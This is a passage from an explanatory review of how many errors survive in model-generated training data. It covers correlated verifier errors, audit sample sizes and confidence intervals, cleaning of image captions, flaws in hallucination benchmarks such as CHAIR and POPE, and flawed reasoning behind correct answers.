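a₁a₂ + φ√(a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂))

Here φ is the correlation between the two verifiers' mistakes on wrong annotations. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the verifiers always make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine leading judge models carry only about two votes' worth of information. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli gave them 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

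The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics, in which k is the number of judges and φ̄ the average correlation:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Nine judges would count as nine votes if φ̄ were 0 and as one vote if it were 1. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ̄, so even a very large panel with this correlation would count as fewer than 2.6 votes.

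The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, whereas a simulation with independent judges of the same quality predicted about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer would need human labels to identify that judge.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs. A filter that kept only these pairs would have discarded about two thirds of the data, and 9.1% of the remaining verdicts would still have been wrong. If the judges had been independent, the error rate would have been roughly 0.02%.

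Judges from different developers were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same one, with average correlations of 0.389 and about 0.44. The most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.603. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also found about two effective votes when the same judges picked the better of two chatbot responses. He didn't test the filtering of training data, and newer models now outperform all nine judges, so the judges' errors in a current pipeline could be more or less correlated.

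Borrowing Kohli's 0.39 as a rough guide shows what is at stake. Take the 1,000 annotations from before, with 200 wrong, and two verifiers that each have false accept and false reject rates of 10%:

- **One verifier:** 20 wrong and 720 correct annotations pass, and the residual error is 2.7%.
- **Two verifiers with independent errors:** 2 wrong and 648 correct annotations pass, and the residual error is 0.3%.
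- **Two verifiers with correlated errors:** about 9 wrong and 676 correct annotations pass, and the residual error is 1.3%.

When the two verifiers' errors are correlated, the second verifier halves the residual error instead of cutting it to a ninth. It also discards fewer correct annotations, since the two verifiers tend to reject the same ones.

The Teacher-Answer gate is a more extreme case, because its four answers come from one model reading one set of notes. If the answers were independent, each would have to repeat a wrong annotation about 83% of the time for 47% of wrong annotations to survive all four. It seems more plausible that the self-teacher repeats some wrong answers nearly every time and others only rarely, in which case the third and fourth answers would catch few additional errors. A check that uses a different kind of evidence, like the numerical check that Mei and Douglas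 added to their model judges, is a better candidate for a second filter than another judgment from a similar model.

### How many annotations must an audit cover?

VisionFoundry's residual error rate of 1% comes from one wrong example among 100 accepted ones. If the audit had happened to include a second wrong example, the rate would have been 2%, and the 25-fold gap between it and the gate's figure would have been about 12-fold.

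A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The exact method, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, asks which true error rates are compatible with the count. For 1 error in 100, the lower end is the rate p at which one or more errors would turn up in only 2.5% of audits:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.03%

The upper end is the rate at which one error or none would turn up in only 2.5% of audits:

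(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 5.4%

The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. The finished VisionFoundry dataset has 10,000 examples, so between about 3 and 540 of them could be wrong if this one run was typical of all ten tasks. Zhou and colleagues call the audit indicative.

The false accept rate is even less certain, because it is estimated from only the 31 wrong examples. One false accept in 31 gives an interval from 0.1% to 17%. In the calculation for harder material, a false accept rate of 17% would raise the residual error from 5% to about 22%. The gate's residual error has a much narrower interval, roughly 21% to 30%, based on 91 errors among 363 accepted answers. So the gate's output clearly had a higher error rate than VisionFoundry's, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

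Small audits are a particular problem for developers who want to show that their data is nearly free of errors. The table gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate when an audit finds no errors or one. These limits are one-sided, so they are slightly lower than the upper ends of the intervals above.

| Accepted annotations audited | Limit with no errors found | Limit with one error found |
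|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

If an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of items checked. Finding no errors in 50 items therefore doesn't rule out that 5% of the annotations are wrong. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor needs to check 299 items and find no errors, or 473 and find only one. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 items with no errors. The size of the dataset makes almost no difference, as long as the sample is random and much smaller than the dataset.

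Auditing only accepted annotations is enough to estimate r, but estimating a and b requires checking rejected ones too. Both audits here did this, which is one of their strengths. It takes more checking when the teacher is good, because a random sample then contains few wrong annotations from which to estimate the false accept rate.

A well-chosen sample makes the estimate slightly more accurate. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a text-only exam, on which its true accuracy was 80.5%. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 human labels, the typical error of the estimate was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample of the same size. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because the sample contained too many answers from tiny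 groups.

Another option is to have a model do the audit and correct for its mistakes. The yield formula can be turned around to give the share of correct annotations from the share that a judge accepts:

1 − e = (y − a) / (1 − a − b)

A judge can easily produce y for a huge sample, but a and b must come from human labels, and dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies any error. With the gate's rates, the denominator is 0.44, so an error of one percentage point in y changes the estimated accuracy by 2.3 points. Choi and colleagues tested 56 combinations of a judge and a model under evaluation. Even under idealized assumptions, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 combinations on the text exam and in none on MMMU-Pro.

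### When human and model auditors disagree

The measured error rate also depends on the auditor's accuracy. Suppose 1% of a dataset is wrong, and the auditor catches every error but also flags 1% of the good annotations. The measured error rate will be about 2%, and a larger sample won't correct the bias. Errors in the reference labels have the same effect. Some of the gate's 91 surviving "errors" could be correct answers that contradict a mistaken human label.

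Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Optimal*, built a text dataset of 1,551 examples for training chatbots that neither flatter users nor dodge their questions. Each example has a scenario, a good response and several responses that are each meant to fail in exactly one way. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, checked every example, and then four graduate students reviewed what was left and rejected 8.8% of it.

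Another graduate student and a model from a different developer, GLM-5-Turbo, then independently audited a random sample of the accepted examples for three kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | Human auditor | Model auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic or contradictory scenario | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Good response distorts the scenario | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Bad response doesn't fail in the intended way | 4.9% | 8.8% |

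The human rates add up to 10.8%, which Wang and colleagues give as the upper bound on the share of examples with any flaw. The share is that high only if no example has two kinds of flaw. If the flaws overlap as much as possible, it is 4.9%. The same reasoning gives a range of 8.8% to 21.8% for the model auditor. These ranges don't include sampling error, and readers can't calculate a confidence interval because Wang and colleagues don't state how many examples the auditors checked.

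Only the distorted responses, at 3.5% or 7.4%, are clearly hallucinations in the sense used here. A bad response that fails in two ways instead of one weakens the training signal but doesn't teach the student a false statement. All these flaws remained after both a model and a person had approved every example, so human review doesn't bring the error rate to zero either.

The model auditor reported more flaws than the human on all nine of the detailed criteria behind the table. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was oversensitive and that the human rates are more reliable. That could be right, because if the human rates are correct, the model only needed to flag 3% to 4% of sound examples by mistake to produce its higher figures. But a human who overlooked about half of the flaws would produce the same pattern. The totals fit either explanation, so a second person would have to judge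 each example that only the model flagged, without knowing who had flagged it.

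## How much hallucination is left in filtered image and video annotations?

Published error rates for image and video data are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Suppose one of the fifteen claims in a five-sentence caption is false. The error rate is then 7% per claim, 20% per sentence and 100% per caption. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) counts whole captions, reporting the share with no false details and the share with at most two.

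Similar-sounding measures of hallucination can give different rates because they count different units. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) checked 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5, a later version of the LLaVA chatbot. Of the objects mentioned in the captions' first claims, 4.1% were hallucinated, but 6.7% of the first claims that mentioned any object contained a hallucinated one. From the fourth claim onward, these rates were 17.9% and 19.9%. Long captions can therefore have a higher error rate than short ones even if the same model wrote both.

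### How HalluciDoctor cleaned the LLaVA data

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, carried out the first systematic study of hallucinations in model-written image training data. They worked mainly on LLaVA's 158,000 annotations, which GPT-4 had written without seeing the photos. Their method removes false phrases and keeps the rest of the text, so no example is lost. It has five steps:

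1. **Extract the claims.** A parser splits each description into short phrases, each naming an object, an attribute of an object or a relation between objects.
2. **Write questions.** ChatGPT writes a question for each phrase. For "man fish on lawn", the question is "Where is the man fishing?"
3. **Ask other models.** Three image models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) answer each question from the image.
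4. **Compare the answers.** A small language model scores how well each answer matches the original phrase, and the average is the phrase's consistency score.
5. **Rewrite.** ChatGPT receives the description and a list of the phrases that scored below 0.5, and deletes those phrases while keeping the sentences fluent.

With m answering models, the consistency score of phrase aᵢ is

ConScoreᵢ = (1/m) Σₓ B(aᵢ, aᵢˣ)

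where aᵢˣ is the answer from model x and B is the match score. If the three answers scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the average would be 0.43 and ChatGPT would delete the phrase, although one model agreed with it.

One description is of a girl reading on the floor of a purple living room. The rewritten version no longer includes a bird "perched near the top of the scene" or the positions of two chairs, but it still includes three potted plants and two teddy bears.

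Yu and colleagues measured the share of sentences with each kind of error before and after cleaning. They also cleaned MiniGPT4-Instruction, a smaller dataset of 3,500 examples.

| Sentences with a false... | LLaVA, before | LLaVA, after | MiniGPT4-Instruction, before | MiniGPT4-Instruction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 28.1% | 8.3% | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Relation | 36.0% | 20.7% | 35.6% | 21.7% |
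| Attribute | 33.7% | 17.1% | 31.6% | 23.8% |

A sentence can contain more than one kind of error, so the share of LLaVA sentences that still had an error after cleaning could be anywhere from 20.7% to 46.1%.

Software produced these rates. The object detector Grounding DINO supplied missing object labels, and another image model, BLIP, judged relations and attributes by how similar the phrase was to the image. Yu and colleagues also rated 200 examples by hand. The total accuracy score rose from 371 for the original data to 451 for the cleaned data, while the quality score barely changed (412 and 405). If they used the same 0 to 3 scale as elsewhere in the study, the maximum was 600, so the cleaned data was still well short of fully accurate.

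Cleaning the data also made the student more accurate. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on each version and had it describe 500 photos not in the training data. The share of sentences with false objects fell from 35.0% to 19.6%, with false relations from 34.8% to 20.5%, and with false attributes from 26.3% to 21.9%. A second student, mPLUG-Owl, also improved on all three measures. MiniGPT-4's total score on MME, a yes-or-no test of perception and reasoning, rose from 1,149 to 1,207. Both training sets had 158,000 examples, so a difference in size can't explain the gains.

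Cleaning removed 70% of the false-object sentences from the training set, but MiniGPT-4 produced only 44% fewer of them after training on the cleaned data, so some of its hallucinations probably have other causes. One possible cause is that some objects usually appear together, which can lead a model to mention a car whenever an image shows a road. Yu and colleagues added training images with objects pasted into scenes where they rarely occur, and the share of sentences with false objects fell further, to 16.6%.

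They also tried other thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed how much the student hallucinated but lowered its MME score to 739. They suggest that at 0.9 the method flags almost every phrase as a hallucination, so it also removes most of the correct content.

### Why false relations and attributes survive more often

The questions may partly explain which errors survive. If a description invents a bird, three models asked what is perched at the top of the scene are unlikely to all say "a bird". A question such as "What is the man's proximity to the river?" already mentions the man and the river, so a model can guess "next to it" without looking closely. If all three models make the same guess, a false relation passes. Attributes have a similar problem, because a model can guess that a fire engine is red.

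Relations also remain difficult for newer models. For *GPIC* (2026), a large image collection, people corrected captions by Qwen3-VL models for 1,520 images, and common errors included counting and spatial relations. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), the most common mistakes in Gemini-3-Pro's long captions were wrong spatial relations for films and posters, misread text for charts and screenshots, and wrong colours and categories for nature photos.

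Some of the difference may also be measurement error. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) found that BLIP was barely better than guessing at telling correct caption sentences from false ones. Yu and colleagues used BLIP on short phrases, which are probably easier. But if it often misjudged relations and attributes, it counted some correct phrases as surviving errors and missed some real errors. The pattern is also weaker in MiniGPT4-Instruction, where false objects fell by 41% and false relations by 39%.

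### Testing the CHAIR measure

Yu and colleagues measured their rates with an extension of CHAIR, the standard automatic measure of object hallucination. CHAIR searches a caption for words that name any of 80 kinds of object, and counts a hallucination when a named object isn't in the image's human labels. The images and labels come from COCO, a large photo collection.

Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, checked the hallucinations that CHAIR counted in captions Qwen3-VL-8B wrote for 500 COCO photos. The official script counted 440, but 127 of these were miscounts that simple language rules could identify. In 80 cases, the script treated the colour orange as the fruit. In 44, it mishandled a word form, for example by reducing "seated" to "seat" and counting it as a chair. Two were negations such as "no dog", and one fitted none of the rules.

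Wang and Lai then had Claude Opus 5.5 check the other 313 against the photos in two independent passes:

| Verdict | Number of the 313 |
|---|---|
| Object absent in both passes | 58 |
| Word used in another sense, such as a "vessel sink" counted as a boat | 114 |
| Object present but missing from the labels | 33 |
| Borderline case of the category | 41 |
| Passes disagreed, or unclear | 67 |

Only 58 of the original 440 (13%) were confirmed as hallucinations. CHAIR had flagged at least one hallucination in 57.8% of the captions, while the double check confirmed at least one in 10.8% of them. Claude can also be wrong, but a second model re-examined 20 of the confirmed cases and agreed on 17.

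The miscounts also distort comparisons between models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same rules removed only 9 of 431 counted hallucinations, partly because its captions are shorter and seldom use "orange" as a colour. By the official count, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated about equally often. Without the miscounts, LLaVA-1.5-7B had 422 hallucinations and Qwen3-VL-8B had 313.

CHAIR also undercounts, because it ignores objects outside its list. Wang and Lai had Claude check every noun in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions for 500 images from another collection, AMBER. Claude confirmed 312 hallucinated objects, and 153 of them were not in AMBER's official vocabulary, which is also a fixed list.

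Missing labels are a problem for any measure based on COCO. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels behind POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in a COCO photo. Two people looked at all 500 photos. Where POPE's answer was "yes", the object was absent in 9.3% of cases and its presence was debatable in 13.8%. Where POPE's answer was "no", the object was present in 1.7% and debatable in 4.3%. The missed objects were often hard to see, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

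An error rate of 1.7% can have a large effect on a count of hallucinations. Suppose an unlabelled object is present in 2% of photos. A captioning model mentions it 80% of the time when it is present and 3% of the time when it isn't. Per 1,000 photos, the model mentions it correctly in 16 and hallucinates it in about 29, but CHAIR counts all 45 as hallucinations, so more than a third of the count is wrong. The wrong "yes" labels have the opposite effect, because they hide hallucinations.

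Correcting POPE's labels changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. By average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Yu and colleagues' cleaned data raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE by 4 to 8 points, but the exact size of that gain is uncertain because about 5% to 6% of POPE's labels are wrong.

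One remedy is to check every extra claim against the image instead of the labels. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a judge model compares a caption with a human reference, and a claim missing from the reference counts as a hallucination only if the image shows it to be false. Ambiguous claims don't count, so the measured hallucination rate is probably too low.

HalluciDoctor measured hallucination rates in the same way before and after cleaning, using the detector and BLIP, so the drop is more trustworthy than the rates themselves. The drop could still be too large, because if the detector and the three answering models all miss a small object, deleting a correct mention of it counts as removing a hallucination. The manual ratings suggest that much of the improvement was real.

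### How well do newer models detect false sentences?

HalDec-Bench avoids the label problem because annotators judged each sentence directly against the image. Saito and colleagues collected about 93,000 sentences from captions by ten models and excluded those the annotators couldn't decide on. When the researchers rechecked 539 sentences, 97% of the labels were right.

Stronger captioning models made fewer errors. ShareGPT's captioner, a small model from 2023, got 26.6% of sentences wrong, compared with 8.2% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for GPT-5. These rates were measured before any filtering, but GPT-5's is lower than any rate Yu and colleagues measured after cleaning the LLaVA data. GPT-5's captions averaged 4.5 sentences, so if errors occurred independently, about 26% of captions would still contain at least one.

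The remaining errors are harder to find. Saito and colleagues asked judge models to score each sentence from 0 to 100. They report the AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct sentence above a random false one, so guessing gives 50%. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, averaged 80%. It reached 85% on ShareGPT's sentences and 76% on GPT-5's, but only 54% on its own. No judge exceeded 62% on Gemini-3-Pro's sentences. Newer models will probably detect more of these errors, but the captions they write may contain subtler ones.

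The judge models did worst on which way something faces and how many objects there are. They also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were correct. The judges saw each sentence on its own, so the difference must come from the sentences' content. Opening sentences tend to be general descriptions, which may be why they scored higher.

A weak judge can still lower the error rate if the developer keeps only the sentences the judge is most sure about, but this discards most of the data. When Saito and colleagues kept the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama-4 scored highest, the error rate fell from 8.2% to 5.0%. This means the filter removed about 88% of the false sentences, but also about 79% of the correct ones.

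Rewriting would save more of the correct text, but it requires finding the false words. Saito and colleagues told models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark it. Even counting partial overlaps as matches, only 24% of the passages marked by the best of the four models matched a passage marked by people. A pipeline that used models to find and rewrite errors in captions this way would often delete the wrong phrase.

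Filtering still helped in a training test. Saito and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on about a million captions from a pool of 5 million. Captions selected by a Qwen3-VL judge gave results 1.3 to 2.4 points better than a random selection on three of four search tests, and slightly worse on the fourth.

### Audits of datasets from 2025 and 2026

Few recent projects measure errors both before and after filtering, but *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) does. In that work, a 4-billion-parameter model screened sentences written by its teacher model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, then split the sentences into claims and checked each against the image. It found a contradiction in 8.5% of the sentences the screen kept (95% interval 5.5% to 11.7%) and in 30.2% of those the screen removed.

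The filter removed only 245 of 5,828 sentences, and nearly half of those were correct. The error rate before filtering, calculated from the kept and removed sentences together, was about 9.4%. The filter lowered it by less than one percentage point and let through roughly 86% of the false sentences.

A filter for *DomainCQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific charts, did much better. GPT-4o removed 19 of 200 question-answer pairs, and people then judged all 200 by the same criteria, which covered general quality and not only hallucination. The reported precision and recall imply that 14 pairs were bad and that GPT-4o removed 13 of them, along with 6 good ones. This leaves 1 bad pair among the 181 kept, or 0.6%, though with so few errors the true rate could be as high as 3%. Judging the charts themselves can be harder. *ChartM³* (2025) found that models with up to 72 billion parameters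 often overlooked data hidden behind other parts of a chart.

The reported accuracy of a medical dataset can depend heavily on which errors are counted. For *3D-RAD* (2025), a set of 170,000 questions about 3D medical scans, eight graduate students checked 75 question-answer pairs each and marked 53 of the 600 as inconsistent with the clinical report. That is an error rate of 8.8%, but the published accuracy of 96.17% corresponds to only 23 errors. The researchers excluded an inconsistent pair only if it also scored poorly on qualities such as clarity and language, and they seem to have counted the other 30 as accurate.

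In *VinDr-CXR-VQA* (2025), two radiologists rated all 100 sampled pairs about chest X-rays as acceptable, after discussing 7 they had disagreed on. With no errors in 100 pairs, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. In *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025), specialists passed 14 of 15 questions that the verifier had accepted. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be from 0.2% to 32%.

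Some audits check answers only against a source text, so they can miss answers that agree with the text but are wrong about the image. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the source Wikipedia text supported 94.6% of encyclopedic answers and 96.5% of answers about visual attributes. Most of the failures were incomplete answers, such as "coconut" for a dish of lentils and coconut.

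There is less evidence for video. *Act2See* (2025) filtered reasoning traces about videos by final answer and by similarity to human-written traces. All 100 traces in a manual check passed, but the check covered general quality, format and consistency with the answer, so it may not have tested every statement about the video. ShareGPT4Video, a set of 40,000 model-captioned videos, had no quality control for its captions, according to *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026). That paper found many subjective phrases in the captions, such as "warm atmosphere", and advises caution in using them for training.

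| Data | Unit | Who checked | Wrong before filtering | Wrong after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, cleaned by Yu and colleagues | Sentence | Object detector and BLIP | 28.1% to 36.0%, depending on error type | 8.3% to 20.7% |
| GPT-4o captions, top 20% kept by Saito and colleagues | Sentence | People | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* | Sentence | Gemma-4-31B | About 9.4% | 8.5% |
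| *DomainCQA* | Question-answer pair | People | 7% | 0.6% |
| *3D-RAD* | Question-answer pair | Graduate students, using clinical reports | Not measured | 3.8% or 8.8% |
| *VinDr-CXR-VQA* | Question-answer pair | Two radiologists | Not measured | 0 of 100 |

The question-answer pairs mostly have lower error rates than the captions, in line with the 1% that Zhou and colleagues measured for simple facts in generated pictures. A short answer has fewer details that can be wrong. But video questions still had a 25% error rate after the Teacher-Answer gate.

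### Why a rejection rate isn't an error rate

Many datasets come with figures only for how much the filters removed, which don't show how many of the removed annotations were wrong. The verifier that Zhou and colleagues used and the Teacher-Answer gate rejected similar shares of their input but left very different error rates.

*ChartPoint* (2025), a set of chart questions, reports pass rates for three quality checks. GPT-4o compared the questions and answers with the underlying data and passed 96% of samples. A check on edited plotting code passed 76%, and 51% passed the test of whether that code ran. The 51% figure reflects code that failed to run, so it has little to do with whether the answers are true.

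For *InstructionBench* (2025), a set of questions about instructional videos, a filter for hallucinated questions removed between 3% and 31% of the data. The higher figure could mean that the questions were worse or that the filter rejected more good ones. *Trust the Model* (2025) filtered 20,000 image-caption pairs from the web down to 3,500, then measured the captions' fluency and their CLIP similarity to the images. A caption that gets one colour wrong could score well on both measures.

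## How often is the reasoning wrong when the final answer is right?

Traces with false steps can pass a final-answer filter, and they reach the right answer in several ways.

A bad method can reach the right answer by luck. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves the correct answer, 1/4. Two mistakes can also cancel each other. A model working out 12 × 5 + 10 might write 50 for the product and then add 20, which still gives 70. In image tasks, the false step can be a visual claim that doesn't affect the answer, as in the earlier car park trace that places all three people to the left of the car.

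A teacher model can also reason backward from the answer if the developer puts it in the prompt. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, gave a teacher model case reports and the correct diagnosis for each. For a patient with nemaline myopathy, a muscle disease, the teacher's trace included "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". The student has to diagnose patients without being given the diagnosis, so this trace is a bad example for it to copy.

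Some of the text that passes verification has nothing to do with the problem. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) gives an example from a problem about Heidi, who needs 45 minutes to paint a wall. The model has to work out how much of it she finishes in 9 minutes. One attempt reached the correct answer, 1/5, and then went on to discuss spelling. The same thing happens with code, because the tests run only the program, while the student model also learns to reproduce the text around it.

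### What counts as flawed reasoning?

Published rates depend on how strict the auditor is. For *Curing Miracle Steps*, four annotators examined correct answers by a 4-billion-parameter maths model and sorted 131 flaws into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 21 were general rules inferred from a few examples, and 18 were unproven assumptions that happened to hold. These three types, which make up more than half of the flaws, are gaps in the argument. They are less serious than false statements but would still lose marks in an exam. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a similarly strict standard, instructing its judge model to count skipped steps as flaws, along with guessing, arithmetic errors and misused theorems.

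The "miracle steps" of the title made up 21 of the 131 flaws. In these, the model wrote confused reasoning and then suddenly produced the correct result. The researchers suspected that it had memorized some answers, so they made it answer without reasoning. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. This fits memorization but doesn't rule out educated guessing.

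### Audits of maths solutions

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports an early audit of Minerva, a Google maths model. The researchers manually checked its solutions to 100 problems from MATH, a collection of school maths problems, with 20 from each of five difficulty levels. About 8% of the correct answers had incorrect or incomplete reasoning. The rate was below 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest.

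All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of 20 correct answers per level. If so, the 30% rate is six solutions out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54%.

It makes sense that the rate rises with difficulty. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by luck in 1% of its attempts at any problem. If it solves an easy problem properly in another 49% of attempts, 2% of its correct answers are lucky. If it solves a hard problem properly in another 1% of attempts, half of its correct answers are lucky. Lewkowycz and colleagues found some evidence of this. On problems where only one of 256 attempts reached the right answer, they estimated that about 30% of the correct attempts had flawed reasoning. Developers who sample many attempts to get at least one correct trace for a hard problem will therefore collect more flawed traces.

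When smaller teacher models get the right answer, their reasoning seems more likely to be wrong. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared data from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, with three times as many solutions sampled from the smaller model because each took about a third of the compute. Among correct answers, the share with wrong reasoning was 7 percentage points higher for the smaller model on MATH and 2 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The researchers rated only 50 solutions per model by hand, so the 7-point gap amounts to three or four solutions, but ratings of 500 solutions by Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a similar pattern.

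Students trained on the smaller model's data still did better. On MATH, a Gemma-7B student's accuracy was about 6% higher in relative terms. But the smaller model's data also covered 6% to 11% more problems and had about twice as many different solutions per problem. These advantages may have outweighed the harm from the extra flawed reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that flawed reasoning is harmless.

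Stronger models also make these mistakes. *Curing Miracle Steps* tested four leading 2025 models on 32 questions, chosen because a small model had answered them correctly only through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates would probably be much lower on ordinary questions.

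### Right answers from misread images

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) looked for false visual claims in the reasoning traces of four 7-billion-parameter image models. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, first described the image, then marked whether each step of the trace made a claim about the image and whether the image supported it. Between 6.9% and 22.0% of the visual steps were false, depending on the model and the benchmark.

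Uppaal and colleagues show examples where the final answer was right anyway, but they don't report how common these were. Their rates include traces with wrong answers, so the rate in data filtered by final answer could be lower.

Final-answer accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model described the image. On MMVP, a test of fine visual details, OpenVLThinker had the highest accuracy of the four models (50.7%) but also the highest share of false visual steps (11.8%). MM-Eureka had the lowest accuracy (30.7%) and the lowest share of false visual steps (6.9%). A model can also describe an image correctly but draw the wrong conclusion, and an answer filter then discards a trace that might still have been useful for training.

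### A medical model with better answers and worse reasoning

Medical explanations are especially hard to check by their final answer, because a single multiple-choice letter can follow many separate claims. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for medical exam questions, keeping only those with correct final answers. Training raised its accuracy on new questions from 72.9% to 76.3%, and from 74.7% to 84.1% with a majority vote over 64 attempts.

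The researchers then had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step of the student's explanations for factual errors. They gave it the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, and told it to ignore tone and style. On the 784 questions that the student got right both before and after training, the share of steps judged wrong rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. On one of these questions, the student's explanation after training mistook an impaired ability to dilute urine for an impaired ability to concentrate it, but still reached the right option.

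On those 784 questions, the share of wrong steps rose by 70%, partly because the trained model wrote fewer steps. The number of wrong steps per explanation rose by 28%, from about 1.8 to 2.3. The reasoning still seems to have got worse. Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and both found an error rate about 13 points higher after training.

The experts found errors in only 4.4% and 8.3% of the steps in the teacher's own explanations, compared with 35.8% and 36.6% for the trained student. The student therefore can't have copied most of its errors from the teacher. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it learned to write like an expert without having the knowledge to get each detail right.

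Some of their other results fit this. Mistral-7B, a weaker student, made fewer wrong steps after training (down from 56.5% to 49.1%), perhaps because it had so much basic knowledge to gain. Qwen3-8B's step errors didn't increase on a set of school science questions with short explanations. But two larger Qwen3 models also got worse, by 6 to 8 points, so more knowledge doesn't fully prevent the problem.

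Wrong reasoning behind right answers is a particular concern when developers use a trained student as the next teacher. The student's answers are more accurate than before, so more of its explanations will pass an answer filter, but those that pass contain more false claims.

About a quarter of the rise in step errors came from 4.3% of the training data. These were explanations for questions DeepSeek couldn't answer, so Jiang and colleagues had shown it the correct option and asked it to reason toward that. Retraining without them reduced the rise from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a sample of 500 questions.

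### What happens when the teacher sees the answer

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in a controlled experiment. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for the same maths problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, while the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it.

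They kept only traces with the correct final answer and found 935 problems that had such a trace under both prompts. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each prompt's traces, using the same settings. Both sets of traces came from the same generator, covered the same problems, had the same number of examples and passed the same correctness filter. The table gives each student's accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

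| Test | Trained with answer hidden | Trained with answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad level) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Showing the answer during trace writing lowered the student's score by 16.2 points on MATH-500 and about 27 on AIME. The student had scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any training, so the traces written without the answer preserved its ability, while those written with it did serious damage. The damaging traces were usually shorter, but length wasn't the cause, because the student still scored 95.0% when Lee and colleagues cut the answer-hidden traces to the same length.

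Next they left the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction. When they told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the student scored 90.7% on MATH-500. Two more neutral prompts, "final-check" and "out-of-band", gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Seeing the answer therefore does little harm by itself, and most of the damage comes from asking the model to justify it.

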